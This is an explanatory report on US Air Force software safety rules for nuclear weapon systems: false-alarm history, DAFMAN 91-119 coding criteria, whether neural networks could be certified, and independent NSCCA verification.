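Critics of the warning system have long argued that its failures could lead to nuclear war. GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that the earlier false alarms had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". If that is right, it seems odd to apply the strictest software rules to a weapon's electronics and not to the computer that provides information the President would use to decide whether to launch it.

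Hart and Goldwater judged that the system as a whole had worked in the 1980 alarms, because people evaluated the false data correctly. They rejected the idea that the alarms had brought the United States close to war. Starting the bombers' engines was a precaution to help them survive an attack, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before a nuclear strike.

The officers also had plenty of practice, since in 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections of possible threats to North America. Only a handful of cases in 1979 and 1980 reached the next stage, a threat assessment conference. As of October 1980, nobody had convened the final stage, a missile attack conference, which would include the President.

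The defense relies on sensors as well as people. US warning checks satellites against radars, a practice that the military calls dual phenomenology. With invented numbers, suppose each type of sensor produces a convincing false attack on one day in a thousand. If the causes are independent, both will do so on the same day only once in a million days:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Suppose both reports reach the decision-maker through one computer, which generates a false matching pair on one day in ten thousand. The combined false alarm is then about a hundred times more likely than the multiplication gives, so two sensors provide full protection only if their data also travel separately.

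In 1980 the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts, but data from the other sensors went only to NORAD, which analyzed them and passed on the results. Before the June alarms, Strategic Air Command's duty officer was supposed to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. Afterward, the command told the officer to compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting them.

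Sagan objects, in the National Security Archive's summary, that the outcome also depended on circumstances. A false alarm during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test might have produced a more dangerous response. The second coincidence was plausible, because on March 15, 1980, Soviet forces launched four real missiles in a submarine exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. If the multiplexer had failed during that exercise, the officers could not have dismissed its messages on the grounds that the sensors showed no launches.

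The simulated attack of 1979 was also more convincing than the random 2s of 1980. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) emphasizes how closely the displays matched a full-scale attack on command centers, bombers and missiles. The officers caught the error because they had other data.

They also had little time. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, said the President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The 1979 warning took almost six minutes to dismiss officially. In June 1980 the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, although the conference went on for much longer. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that plans to launch while under attack had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already occurred.

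The defenders are right that people have to believe a false warning before they act on it, and that they can compare it with other evidence. This is a good reason to have different rules for warning software than for a weapon's electronics, but it doesn't justify weaker ones, because the people who are supposed to catch the software's errors depend on software for most of what they see.

False warnings also threaten the "always" requirement. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion after officers had decided that the June 3 data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. In his memorandum to Carter, Brown raised the concern that people might ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones.

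## What must certified code look like?

The Air Force regulates how programmers design and write software that can affect a Critical Signal, because a weapon acts on any valid command that reaches it, whereas an officer can compare a warning display with other evidence. The criteria are in chapters 8 to 10 of the Department of the Air Force's software manual, DAFMAN 91-119. Chapter 8 covers all software that must pass either of the independent checks. Chapter 9 adds rules for programs that run on processors, and chapter 10 does the same for programmable and custom-built chips. A program office that cannot meet a requirement must obtain a deviation. The manual seldom explains why a rule exists, so readers often have to infer the reason from the engineering.

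### Acting only on human intent

Every Critical Signal starts with a person's deliberate act, so designers should avoid any system in which doing nothing counts as consent. The manual's example is a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator activates a switch. An injured or distracted crew member would consent without knowing it.

The software must receive two distinct human affirmations before it issues the final irreversible signal for launch or release, and the operator must not be able to give either one by accident. Prearming and authorization are enough, as are prearming and the release or launch command. Once the crew has given both affirmations, the software may send the final signal automatically. An authorization code entered before the mission began does not count. This rule does not itself require the two affirmations to come from different people.

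Withdrawing consent takes only one action. The difference makes sense because a mistaken withdrawal interrupts a mission, whereas a mistaken consent removes one of the barriers to a detonation. After a withdrawal, the software must cancel the signal and return to its previous state within the longest delay that operations can accept or the time left before an irreversible event such as release, whichever is shorter. An unrecoverable failure counts as a withdrawal, and the software must then try to send a Safing Command even if the weapon is about to lose power.

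Cockpit displays need their own rules because one button may have several functions. A second press of the button that selected MONITOR should not select SAFE, and a second press of LOCK should not select UNLOCK. On a multi-crew aircraft, only one person at a time may control the weapon system.

The prearm command has the tightest restrictions. It is a unique signal, a pattern of bits that the weapon recognizes. Neither the source code nor the configuration files may contain the pattern in directly usable form, and the software may assemble it only after an operator acts. If a complete copy were stored in memory, a single faulty instruction could send it.

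In an invented eight-bit example, far shorter than a real signal would be, the program stores 11001100 and the crew's switch supplies 10010110. Neither number is a command by itself. The software compares the two and writes a 1 wherever they differ, which gives the command 01011010. After sending the signal, the software must overwrite every memory location that held it with an unrelated value, such as all ones. It must also erase other Critical Signals after use, except the Safing Command, presumably because a leftover copy of it could do little harm.

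### Commands that cannot turn into other commands

Electrical noise, radiation or a failing chip can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1 or back. Programmers often number commands 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is dangerous in nuclear command software. If 00000000 means "no consent" and 00000001 means "consent", flipping the last bit changes "no consent" to "consent" without anyone having given it.

The manual therefore requires valid values to be complex patterns of ones and zeros that differ from one another in as many bits as possible. The number of bits in which two words of equal length differ is called their Hamming distance. The manual forbids all zeros and all ones, probably because a dead or disconnected part tends to produce them. This rule also ensures that memory the software has overwritten with ones can never look like a valid command.

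Two candidate pairs show how the rule works.

| First command | Second command | Bits that differ | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01011010 | 10100101 | 8 of 8 | No, because they are complements |
| 01011010 | 10100011 | 6 of 8 | Yes |

The first pair has the largest possible Hamming distance, but every 0 in one word is a 1 in the other. A single fault that inverted a whole line, such as two swapped wires, would turn one command into the other. Hamming distance, a good measure of safety when bits fail separately, is misleading here because one cause can flip them all. The second pair gives up two bits of distance to remove that danger.

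The manual also requires that two flipped bits never produce another valid value, so any two valid words must differ in at least three bits. Suppose a designer chose 01011010 for "safe" and 01011001 for "prearm". Flipping the last two bits would turn "safe" into "prearm", and the receiver could not detect the error. If "prearm" were 10100011 instead, the same two flips would produce 01011001, which would not be a valid command, so the software could reject it. No other two flips could turn "safe" into "prearm" either, because the two words would differ in six bits.

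This protection adds to one in the hardware, where memory must correct any single wrong bit and detect any two. Three wrong bits can cause such memory to flip a fourth by mistake, but if the two commands differed in six bits, the result would still be two bits short of the other command.

The software must not guess what a damaged prearm signal or authorization code was supposed to be. If two valid commands differ in three bits, and two of those bits flip in the first command, the result is two bits away from the original but only one bit away from the other. A program that picked the nearest valid command would pick the wrong one. The manual makes an exception for standard error-correcting codes, whose behavior engineers can work out mathematically in advance.

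Eight bits are too few for three commands if every pair must differ in at least six bits. At each bit position, at most two of the three pairs can differ, because at least two of the words must agree there. Eight positions therefore give at most 16 differences, but three pairs with six differences each need 18. The manual allows designers to combine variables, for example by setting and reading two 32-bit words as one, which leaves room for many more commands.

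A pattern that represents a command must not also represent a state of the system, or the software might mistake one for the other. If a command passes through several functions, designers should consider having each function change it arithmetically. For example, three functions might add 5, 11 and 17 to the command's value. The last function checks that the value has risen by 33, so it would detect a fault that skipped the second function, because the value would be 11 too low.

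None of this would stop an attacker who knew the patterns, so signals between components also need protection against forgery. A receiver must authenticate the sender of any signal that crosses a medium outside the weapon system's immediate control.

### Running the same way every time

Test results are evidence about a fielded program only if it behaves as it did in the test. Many of the coding rules exist to make that true:

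- The software may not change its own instructions or those of another application.
- It may not start until the system has loaded and verified every instruction and start-up file, and the system must assume that loading failed until it receives confirmation.
- It must occupy the same places in memory each time it runs. This rules out just-in-time compilation, in which a program produces some of its machine instructions while running.
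- It may not request more memory after start-up, when the request might fail or take an unpredictable time.
- It may not contain global variables, which any part of a program can change, or variables that have no initial value.
- A function that calls itself must have a limit on how many times it does so.

Together, the rules against requesting memory and using global variables limit where a program can keep its state. A programmer would probably reserve the memory in advance and make each variable visible only to the component that needs it. This fits the manual's requirement that components interact only through specific functions.

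The ban on unused code has a similar purpose. If a fault made the processor jump to an old routine that nobody had tested, the test results would not predict what happened next. The preferred check is statement coverage, in which testers run the program and record whether every statement has executed. Some statements are hard to execute in a test, such as those that handle a rare hardware failure. The ban therefore has exceptions, although its one-sentence wording implies otherwise. The developer may keep code that is untestable by its nature but should document it in the Nuclear Surety Evaluation. The developer may also keep obsolete code if it is still tested.

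Each flash memory cell wears out after a limited number of erasures, so many devices spread the wear by moving data around. The manual prohibits this wherever the data could directly affect software that can affect Critical Signals, unless the developer tests every possible combination of apparent and actual address.

Stricter timing rules apply to software that cancels Critical Signals or issues Safing Commands. Such software must not use algorithms with random execution or let the system choose a processor core while the program is running. It must also prevent or resolve deadlock, in which two tasks each wait for something the other holds. The manual recommends "priority inversion" for this purpose, which looks like a slip, because the term normally means a fault in which an urgent task waits for a less urgent one. The intended remedy is probably priority inheritance, which temporarily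 raises the priority of the task causing the wait.

Each nuclear critical processor also needs a hardware watchdog timer, which works much like the keep-alive device. If the software gets stuck and stops resetting the timer, the system shuts down into a safe state. The watchdog can't detect a program that keeps resetting the timer while calculating the wrong answer, so the software must also check for other faults, report them to the operator, and stop all Critical Signals if it cannot recover.

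The developer must define the maximum acceptable rates for temporary and recoverable faults. The manual gives no numbers for these rates, although the companion hardware manual gives numerical limits on inadvertent signals.

### Keeping programs apart

Partitioning confines each program to its own area of memory. The processor's memory management unit enforces the boundaries by checking each attempt to read, write or execute. At a minimum, the processor may read and execute instructions but not overwrite them, may change variables but not execute them, and may only read constants. If a fault causes a display program to attempt a write to the memory that holds the prearm logic, the hardware blocks it.

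Programs that share a processor need separation in time as well as memory, because otherwise one program can use up all the processor's time. ARINC 653, an avionics standard for operating systems, defines partitions in both space and time. A real-time operating system, which schedules tasks so that they meet deadlines, must conform to ARINC 653 or provide equivalent separation of memory. The manual applies this requirement mainly where a failure could prevent the cancellation of a Critical Signal or the sending of a Safing Command.

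Ordinary desktop operating systems cannot reliably meet such deadlines, and they contain far more code than a reviewer could check. The Air Force therefore bars general-purpose computers from any component that can affect a Critical Signal. It still allows these computers to run test equipment or verify security credentials.

Programmable chips need different checks because their code describes a circuit. The recommended language is VHDL (Very High-Speed Integrated Circuit Hardware Description Language). The system must check the chip's program for unauthorized changes each time it loads, unless the manufacturer has permanently fused the program into the chip. The Safety Center prefers fused chips. For a custom-built chip, the independent checkers must show that the finished product is logically equivalent to the source code, so that nobody can add circuitry at the factory unnoticed. If a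 developer builds a processor inside a programmable chip, any program that runs on it must also meet the software rules.

### Does the language list conflict with official security advice?

For new software, the manual recommends only Ada, C and C++. Programmers may use assembly language, which closely mirrors the processor's own instructions, if the Safety Center approves. It would do so for start-up code or time-critical routines, for example. The list is more than a recommendation, because the manual separately requires a standardized, mature language and names the same three as the test of compliance. A developer who preferred Rust would probably need a deviation. (Modified software generally has to stay in its original language.)

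C and C++ do not prevent a program from writing outside the memory set aside for its data. In June 2025, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly urged developers to adopt memory-safe languages, which have built-in protection against such errors. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages the most comprehensive defense against this class of flaw, and NSA (2025) recommends them for software in general. It seems strange that the Air Force would accept C in a nuclear weapon system when both agencies urge other developers to move away from it.

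Ada is on both lists, so a developer can follow the Air Force and the security agencies at once by writing in it. NSA's *Software Memory Safety* lists Ada as memory safe, along with Rust, Java, Python and several others. AdaCore, a company with a commercial interest in Ada, points out that the 2025 guidance highlights Ada too. Using several of the other languages would break different rules in the manual. Java and Python programs routinely request memory while they run, and Java commonly relies on just-in-time compilation.

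The Air Force's other rules also remove some of the errors that memory-safe languages prevent. Breaker Rolfe (2025), in *CISA and NSA Call for Shift to Memory Safe Languages*, mentions two kinds, use-after-free errors and buffer overflows. A use-after-free error occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already released. Software that neither requests nor releases memory after start-up has little opportunity to make this mistake. The rules are less effective against buffer overflows, which occur when a program writes past the end of the space reserved for some data. If a C program writes a ninth value into a list with room for eight, it may overwrite a neighboring variable. Partitioning protects other programs from this error, but it doesn't protect the program's own variables, one of which might record whether the crew has consented.

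Developers must follow an industry coding standard, such as the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association's standard for C, and should check their code against it with an automated tool. These tools find many overflows but may miss some. A program written in Ada would normally detect the ninth value as it ran and raise an error, which the software could then treat as a fault.

ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes the security agencies as accepting that other languages sometimes "remain practical necessities", and gives old systems and existing code as examples. That is a good reason to keep C in a missile that has used it for decades, but a much weaker reason to use it in new code. The critics are right to the extent that the manual treats C and Ada equally for new software without explaining why. Preferring Ada and requiring a written justification for any new C would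 resolve most of the conflict without relaxing any other rule.

### Do the rules reflect older practice?

A real-time operating system must have been on the market for at least five years, and its manufacturer must have updated the core of its scheduler less than twice a year on average. Years of use by other customers help to expose defects, so this is a reasonable way to judge a product whose source code the developer does not have to review. But a new operating system with a mathematical proof that it separates programs correctly would fail, while an older one with no proof could pass.

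The same rule requires the manufacturer to have added new functions and fixed defects at least once a year, presumably to ensure that someone still supports the product. Read literally, it would exclude a small, finished operating system in which nobody had found a defect for a year, even though that might be the best one available.

Multi-core processors also fit the manual awkwardly. Its concern about their shared memory is old but still valid. A second core can also delay the first by competing for that memory, even if neither program contains an error. Better partitioning can help, and the manual allows it.

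The Air Force manual differs most sharply from current Defense Department policy in how software reaches its users. *DOW CIO Issues Instruction to Accelerate Mission Software* (Vance, 2026) describes a department-wide instruction, effective September 8, 2026, that directs the department's components to run automated pipelines for continuous integration and delivery, in which each change passes through automatic tests and can go into service quickly. The instruction also covers national security systems. The Air Force manual prohibits continuous delivery of nuclear critical software, on the grounds that such delivery relies on the developer's own testing and would bypass the independent check.

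The two policies can coexist, because the manual leaves the choice of development method to the program office. Developers could use an automated pipeline to build and test nuclear critical code every day, as long as the pipeline did not also put the code into service. The manual already requires current methods such as automated unit tests and static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. It also recommends fuzzing, another current method, which feeds a program large numbers of unexpected inputs. The Air Force has mainly kept one earlier practice, which is that it does not accept the developer's tests as sufficient. That practice is not wrong just because it is old or because tools are now faster.

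### What has the 2025 rewrite changed?

Nothing yet, as far as the public record shows, because no rewritten edition appears to be public.

The published accounts describe aims but give no new criteria. According to Segura, the Safety Center wants to give acquisition programs more flexibility and keep up with emerging technology, cyber requirements and changing Defense Department standards. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the Weapons Safety Division, promised to help program offices meet those standards "without slowing you down". He said the most useful feedback came from the program offices, since they have to carry out the guidance. Asking them is a sensible way to find rules that do not work, though they also bear the cost and delay of certification.

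"Flexibility" might mean a wider choice of languages and operating systems, or a change in who can approve an exception. Neither Segura's article nor the Air Force Safety Center's photo caption specifies which. Updated references seem most likely, because the manual still cites the superseded surety directive. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), the policy directive above the manual, made that change in January 2026 but added no technical criteria for software.

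### Could a trained neural network meet the criteria?

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts to fit examples. Neither the 2022 manual nor the 2026 policy directive mentions neural networks or machine learning. Since the manual's definition of software includes data files, a developer could not exempt the weights by calling them data.

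If a designer put a network in the path of a Critical Signal, perhaps to judge whether the conditions for prearming were present, the network could meet more of the criteria than one might expect.

| Criterion | Could a trained network meet it? |
|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | Yes, if its weights stay fixed after certification |
| Fixed memory map and no new memory after start-up | Yes, if its size is fixed |
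| No random execution | Yes, if the same input always gives the same output |
| Response within a time limit | Yes, if it does the same number of calculations for every input |
| No unused code | Yes, but the usual test would reveal little |
| Source code that a reviewer can understand and audit | Not for the weights, except perhaps in a very small network |
| Safety requirements traced to individual functions | Probably not |
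| A Critical Signal only when all preconditions hold | Only with a proof, a complete test or separate conventional checks |

A developer could write a neural network's calculations in C or Ada and store its weights as read-only constants. But graphics processors, which often run these networks, may add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, and rounding can then change the result slightly. A single processor that always added them in the same order would avoid this.

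Formal compliance with a statement coverage requirement might mean little for a neural network. The network's code may consist of a few loops that multiply and add, so a single run on almost any input would execute every statement and achieve full coverage. In ordinary code, different decisions usually appear as different branches, and coverage at least shows whether testers have tried them. In a neural network, the decisions depend on the weights, which a coverage tool does not examine.

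Source code, including automatically generated code, must be something independent reviewers can understand and easily audit. This requirement is a more serious obstacle for neural networks, because a reviewer can read the multiplication loop but cannot tell which safety requirement one weight among thousands serves. Developers must also trace each requirement down to the lowest unit of software, usually a single function, and give the functions that initiate or pass on Critical Signals only that purpose. But training tends to spread a network's behavior across many weights.

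Testing could not easily fill the gap. A network with 16 one-byte inputs has 2<sup>128</sup> possible input combinations, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Ordinary programs can have as many combinations, but a reviewer can often reason about whole groups of them by reading the code. Mathematical tools can prove certain limits on the outputs of some networks, and such proofs would be much better evidence than a sample of tests. But someone would first have to state the required behavior exactly, which is hardest for the tasks that make a network attractive, such as recognizing an object in an image.

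A very small network would avoid the problem because a developer could test every possible input. Two one-byte inputs have only 65,536 combinations, and the manual already allows exhaustive testing for the software that moves data around flash memory. But the developer could then replace the network with a table of the 65,536 answers.

Some uses would conflict directly with the manual. A network that cleaned up a noisy prearm signal by choosing the most likely original would be repairing it by guesswork. If a network interpreted a crew member's speech as consent, it might mistake background conversation for an affirmation, so the designer would have to prove that nobody could consent by accident.

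The designer could surround the network with conventional code that checked every precondition without relying on the network. If those checks were sufficient, a wrong answer from the network could not cause an unauthorized signal, and the network would contribute little to safety. If even one check relied on the network, the certifiers would need evidence about the network itself.

A network that could only make the weapon safe would still need the strictest check, because a Safing Command is a Critical Signal and a network that initiated one would be nuclear critical. Frequent false alarms would also disable weapons that the President had ordered into use. A network that only received status information over a one-way link would be much easier to accept because it would be outside the signal path.

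A program office that wanted to put a network inside the path would probably need deviations from several of the published criteria, including those on requirements tracing and preconditions. The Safety Center would then have to judge the network without a published standard for how much evidence is enough.

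## Who verifies the software, and how?

The developer's own tests are not enough for certification, so the Department of the Air Force manual DAFMAN 91-119 describes three kinds of nuclear safety verification. Independent teams carry out the strictest kind, Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), as well as Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE). The developer usually carries out the third kind, Nuclear Safety Regression Testing.

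| | NSCCA | NSATE | Nuclear Safety Regression Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that the software meets its nuclear safety requirements and does nothing else that could violate nuclear safety, by accident or by design | Show that the software meets its nuclear safety requirements | Show that a change outside the nuclear critical code has not affected Critical Signals |
| Independence | Separate organization with its own tools and its own procedures for finding sabotage | Separate organization with its own tools, though it may use the developer's procedures | None required |
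| Deliverables | Plan, including security measures against sabotage; report sent directly to the Safety Center | Plan; report sent directly to the Safety Center | Test results in the Nuclear Surety Evaluation |

The Safety Center chooses the kind of verification according to what the software does and, if it is already certified, what has changed. The presence of a person can make the difference. A security system that protects the weapon system together with human guards needs NSATE, whereas one that does so entirely by itself needs NSCCA. (A system that the National Security Agency has certified needs neither.)

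A weapon system's design can shift the need for verification from one component to another, as with navigation software. A component that provides navigation data normally needs NSATE, but it may not if the weapon system combines two independent sources that work in different ways, such as radar and inertial sensors, because an error in one source would make it disagree with the other. The software that combines the two would most likely need NSCCA, since a fault there could corrupt the location the weapon system uses to validate the target.

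Regression testing is cheaper because the developer and the verifier can share everything, including staff. It still has to include all the developer's tests that check whether Critical Signals operate only when authorized and Safing Commands always work. The tests should concentrate on the interfaces between the changed software and the nuclear critical software, because a test of the whole system may miss an error there.

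### Following one NSCCA

Suppose the invented aircraft's switch reader, which turns a crew member's consent into a prearm message, needs an NSCCA. The details below are also invented, but the sequence of steps comes from the manual.

The team begins with the Certification Requirements Plan, which allocates safety requirements to the parts of the weapon system. It turns the requirements for the switch reader into Nuclear Safety Objectives, which are high-level goals, and breaks those down into Nuclear Safety Requirements, which are specific enough to verify. The procedures come last:

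- **Allocated requirement:** The software initiates Critical Signals only in response to human intent.
- **Objective:** The switch reader creates a prearm message only after a crew member has given consent.
- **Safety requirement:** The switch reader creates no prearm message while the switch is in the "no consent" position.
- **Procedure:** Find every path through the source code that leads to the function that builds the message, and confirm that each path checks the switch. Then run the program with the switch off, interrupt its power, send it corrupted data, and record any prearm message.

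One objective would normally lead to several safety requirements. Another might cover what happens if the switch's electrical contacts disagree about its position.

The team has to trace these links in both directions. Tracing from requirements to procedures might reveal an allocated requirement that no procedure covers, and tracing back might reveal a procedure that serves no allocated requirement. In the second case, either the test is unnecessary or somebody left a requirement out of the plan.

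A verification plan covers the objectives, safety requirements, procedures and tools, and how the team will stay independent. The Safety Center must approve the plan before the team carries it out, but the team may submit it in parts.

The team then assembles its own tool chain, the compilers, linkers and related programs that turn source code into instructions the processor can run. The developer supplies only what the team needs to duplicate the development environment. Everything else comes from the original provider, such as the company that makes the compiler.

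Next, the team examines the source code of the version that the program office expects to certify. The team may use design documents and models to understand the code, but may not base its evaluation on them alone, since the code might not do what the documents describe. If the software is a modified version of a certified program, the team must also analyze every component that interfaces with it.

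The final tests run on hardware equivalent to the production version, or on an emulation the team can show is equivalent. The test data must represent real operational use, including the environments the weapon might encounter on the way to its target. The Air Force considers analysis and inspection generally suitable for showing compliance, but notes that running the software is more likely to reveal abnormal behavior, especially in a complex system. The procedure for the switch reader therefore uses both.

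### Comparing the programs bit for bit

Finally, the team compiles the source code with its own tools and compares the result, bit for bit, with the program the developer delivered. A match is strong evidence that the delivered program came from the source code the team examined. If somebody had added an instruction to the program after compiling it, the source code would look normal, but the two programs would differ.

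For this comparison to work, the team has to use the same tool chain as the developer. Otherwise the two programs might differ even if nobody had tampered with either. But the team should not get its copy of the compiler from the developer. If that copy had been tampered with, it could insert the same hidden instruction into both programs, and they would still match. Getting the compiler from the original provider removes that risk, but the provider's own copy could still be faulty.

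Two builds of the same source code can differ even when nobody has tampered with them, for example because a compiler writes the date into each program. The team can then disassemble the programs, turning the machine code back into readable instructions, and check whether the difference matters.

The manual requires independent tools but states only that the team "should" make the comparison. That wording seems too weak, because without the comparison the team might carefully review the source code of a different program from the one that goes into the weapon system.

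The team sends its report directly to the Safety Center. For each procedure, the report gives an identifier, the name of the person who carried it out and the result. The Nuclear Surety Evaluation contains a summary.

### How independent the team must be

Teams for both NSCCA and NSATE must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. A team and the developer must not belong to the same company. If both are government organizations, their chains of command must not meet below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. A manager worried about the developer's schedule therefore cannot simply order the verifiers to hurry.

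A former verifier also may not join the development team on the same program for three years or the length of the most recent software release cycle, whichever is longer. A verifier who left in January 2026 would have to wait until January 2029 if the cycle lasted 18 months, or until January 2030 if it lasted four years. The verifier could still do other work for the same contractor.

This rule stops verifiers from taking their methods to the developer. Chapter 4 sets no similar waiting period for a programmer who moves from the developer to the verifiers. This looks like a gap, because that person might check their own code. The Safety Center could still object, since it must agree that the verifying organization is independent.

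As an exception to the separation, the developer and the verifiers may share an expensive test laboratory, but not at the same time. The verification plan must explain how they will protect the verification team's independence. For an NSCCA, sharing also needs a justification and government-approved oversight. The program office should review the team's work with the Safety Center at least once a year.

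### Why the developer must not learn how the team found a fault

When the team finds a fault, it writes a Discrepancy Report and sends it to the program office. The Safety Center or its delegate decides whether the fault affects safety, and the developer must fix or mitigate any fault that does. The report may not contain anything that would let the developer work out which procedure revealed the fault. Verifiers sign nondisclosure agreements that cover their requirements, procedures and methods.

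Suppose the switch reader creates a stray prearm message when it receives a corrupted status message during a restart, and the team discovers this by sending a status message that is too short. A hurried programmer who knew how the team found the fault might only add a check for short messages. The software would then pass the same test, although a message of the right length with the wrong contents could still trigger the fault. A programmer who knows only that the software created a prearm message without consent has to look for every way that could happen.

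Secrecy also keeps the tests useful for checking later versions, because a developer who has seen a test can write code to pass it. A saboteur could write code that behaved correctly whenever it recognized the test.

Repairs probably take longer because the developer may struggle to reproduce a fault from a description of its effects. The manual is also slightly inconsistent about what the developer may see. Its summary table rules out sharing the team's safety requirements and safety-related findings, but a Discrepancy Report is a finding, and it should refer to the safety requirement that the software failed to meet. Presumably the program office passes on enough to identify the failure and withholds the rest.

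### Assuming malice, and verifying "never"

Evaluators performing an NSATE assume any faults are accidental. An NSCCA team also considers whether somebody put them there on purpose, which changes both what the team looks for and how it works.

The team must write its own requirements and procedures for finding sabotage. It may not see the developer's versions until it has finished, presumably so that it does not inherit the developer's blind spots. It must also protect its analysis from sabotage, because a saboteur who could not hide a fault in the software might try to alter the test that would find it. Its records of source code, tools and procedures must be non-repudiable, meaning that nobody who makes a change can later deny it.

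Apparent sabotage must be reported directly to the Safety Center, even if a team finds it during an NSATE. Ordinary Discrepancy Reports may go through the program office, which chose the developer and depends on its work. With the direct route, the office cannot delay a report of sabotage, and fewer people learn of the suspicion.

Deliberate faults are harder to find by testing than accidental ones because their author can choose when they appear. For example, a hidden instruction might act only when a 32-bit input has one particular value out of about 4.3 billion. A million random tests would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting that value. Someone reading the source code might notice the odd comparison in minutes.

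Even without a saboteur, verifying that something can never happen is harder than verifying that something works. Analytic Design Laboratories, a small company that sought research funding to build NSCCA tools, gives the example of a missile that must not launch without authorization codes. A tester can check that the missile launches with the right codes by entering them in a simulated launch, but to verify that it cannot launch without them, the tester would have to rule out every other route to a launch, including routes nobody has thought of. The company notes that engineers conventionally call such negative requirements untestable.

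The team may still be able to verify a requirement that it cannot test. For the switch reader, it could turn "never" into a set of statements to check one at a time: only one function builds the prearm message, every path to that function checks the switch, and no other program can write to the memory it uses. If the statements are true and cover every route, the software cannot create a prearm message without consent, so long as the hardware works as specified. Many of the Air Force's coding rules make this kind of argument easier. Fixed memory, strict partitions and single-purpose functions all reduce the number of routes the team has to rule out. The argument would still fail if the statements missed a route.

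The Air Force does not certify components of nuclear critical software separately. Two components may each be safe alone but unsafe together on one processor, so the team has to consider how components interact.

### Origins in the Minuteman program

Independent checks of missile software go back to the 1960s. Wallace and Fujii (1989), in *Software Verification and Validation*, a National Institute of Standards and Technology guide, trace the method to the loss of a Mariner space probe. A small programming error had caused its Atlas rocket to steer using the wrong radar data. (They date the loss to 1961, but NASA launched Mariner 1 in July 1962.) The Air Force then required an independent review of the guidance equations and software for all mission-critical space launches.

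*Software Validation Study* (Brosius, 1973) gives the fullest public account of early practice on nuclear missiles. Brosius worked for Autonetics, which wrote the onboard software for the Minuteman missiles, and studied his own company's methods under an Air Force contract. For Minuteman II, whose development began in 1962, an outside agency verified the software, but only "in a very limited sense", as an extra safeguard against unauthorized or inadvertent launch and for flight safety. On Minuteman III, the outside check expanded to other aspects of the program and became established practice.

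This was probably the beginning of NSCCA, since it had the same purpose and the same separation from the developer. The public record does not make clear when the Air Force adopted the name, or how closely the early checks resembled the current ones. Wallace and Fujii's list of verification standards begins with a 1970 Air Force regulation that made design certification mandatory for nuclear weapon software. The list also includes a 1981 Navy instruction for nuclear cruise missiles and a later Army regulation.

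Brosius considered the Minuteman process successful overall, but called the developer's testing of the software itself "marginally adequate for even current needs". Programmers generally decided for themselves when they had done enough initial testing, and documented little of it. The later verification of the ground program was more systematic, with tests planned for each requirement.

The flight program was checked less rigorously, as the programmers who wrote it did almost all the verification, using a simulator that nobody had formally validated. Autonetics had debugged the simulator, the flight program and another company's targeting program at the same time, and generally resolved problems in the simulator so that the system "worked". Errors in the program for the first Minuteman III test flight from Florida were found only after the flight, although careful scrutiny of the simulator's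 output would have revealed them. The missile's computer had only 14,137 words of memory, so programmers could miss errors even in a small program they had written themselves.

A disagreement between TRW and Autonetics did more to expose errors. TRW, which developed the targeting program, had its own model of the missile's flight, and the two companies could not agree on why some simulated flights missed their expected impact points. They compared their models, changed both the simulator and the targeting program, and explained most of the main discrepancies. This illustrates why a second team should do its own work, although it was not an NSCCA. If TRW had copied Autonetics' model, the two companies might have agreed on the wrong answer.

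### Is independence worth the cost?

Critics of independent verification say it is slow and expensive. Nobody seems to have published what an NSCCA costs, how long it takes or how many faults these analyses have found, so it is hard to judge whether the Air Force gets good value.

Wallace and Fujii list higher cost and more dealings with the developer as the disadvantages of a fully independent team. The largest part of the time the developer spends dealing with the team goes to responding to its reports. Putting the verifiers inside the developer's engineering or quality assurance group would be cheaper, but they would lose objectivity in the engineering group and the ability to do their own analysis and testing in the quality assurance group. After reviewing two studies of ordinary software, Wallace and Fujii concluded that the savings from finding errors early outweigh the cost of verification.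 That is encouraging, but an NSCCA has costs that ordinary verification lacks, such as security measures against sabotage.

Qualified teams may also be scarce. In 2026 the Air Force was still looking at its options for Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman III. SamSearch's *Nuclear Surety Cross Check Analysis (NSCCA)* (2026) reproduces a March request for information on NSCCA, NSATE or other independent verification of the missile's software. A second request, in April, covered the missile's programmable chips. In it, the Air Force asked companies how many people they had with Top Secret clearances and nuclear experience, and whether their facilities could handle highly classified data, according to Scout's *Nuclear Surety Cross Check Analysis (NSCCA) for FPGA* (2026). Few companies are likely to have both the people and the facilities, and the independence rules exclude Sentinel's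 software developer. Experience with chips may be rarer still, since Analytic Design Laboratories calls NSCCA of hardware "a new discipline" that needs its own methods.

Pressure to save money can weaken the analysis. The same company reports that NSCCA once covered a whole program, but that budget cuts had narrowed it to the changes and their effects on existing code. It adds that analysts had missed problems because they did not fully consider those effects. The company was trying to sell tools to solve this problem, and its undated proposal gives no numbers, so the claim is weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, it is difficult to know when to stop analyzing old code. The manual requires the team to analyze at least every component that interfaces with modified software, but a change could also affect other components.

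The Air Force answers the complaint alongside its ban on continuous delivery of nuclear critical software. It says that relying on tests by the developer and the program office goes against the Department of Defense's surety policy, which calls for additional safeguards on nuclear weapons. It adds that aviation regulators in the United States and Europe also require independent verification, as does the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for safety-critical software in power plants.

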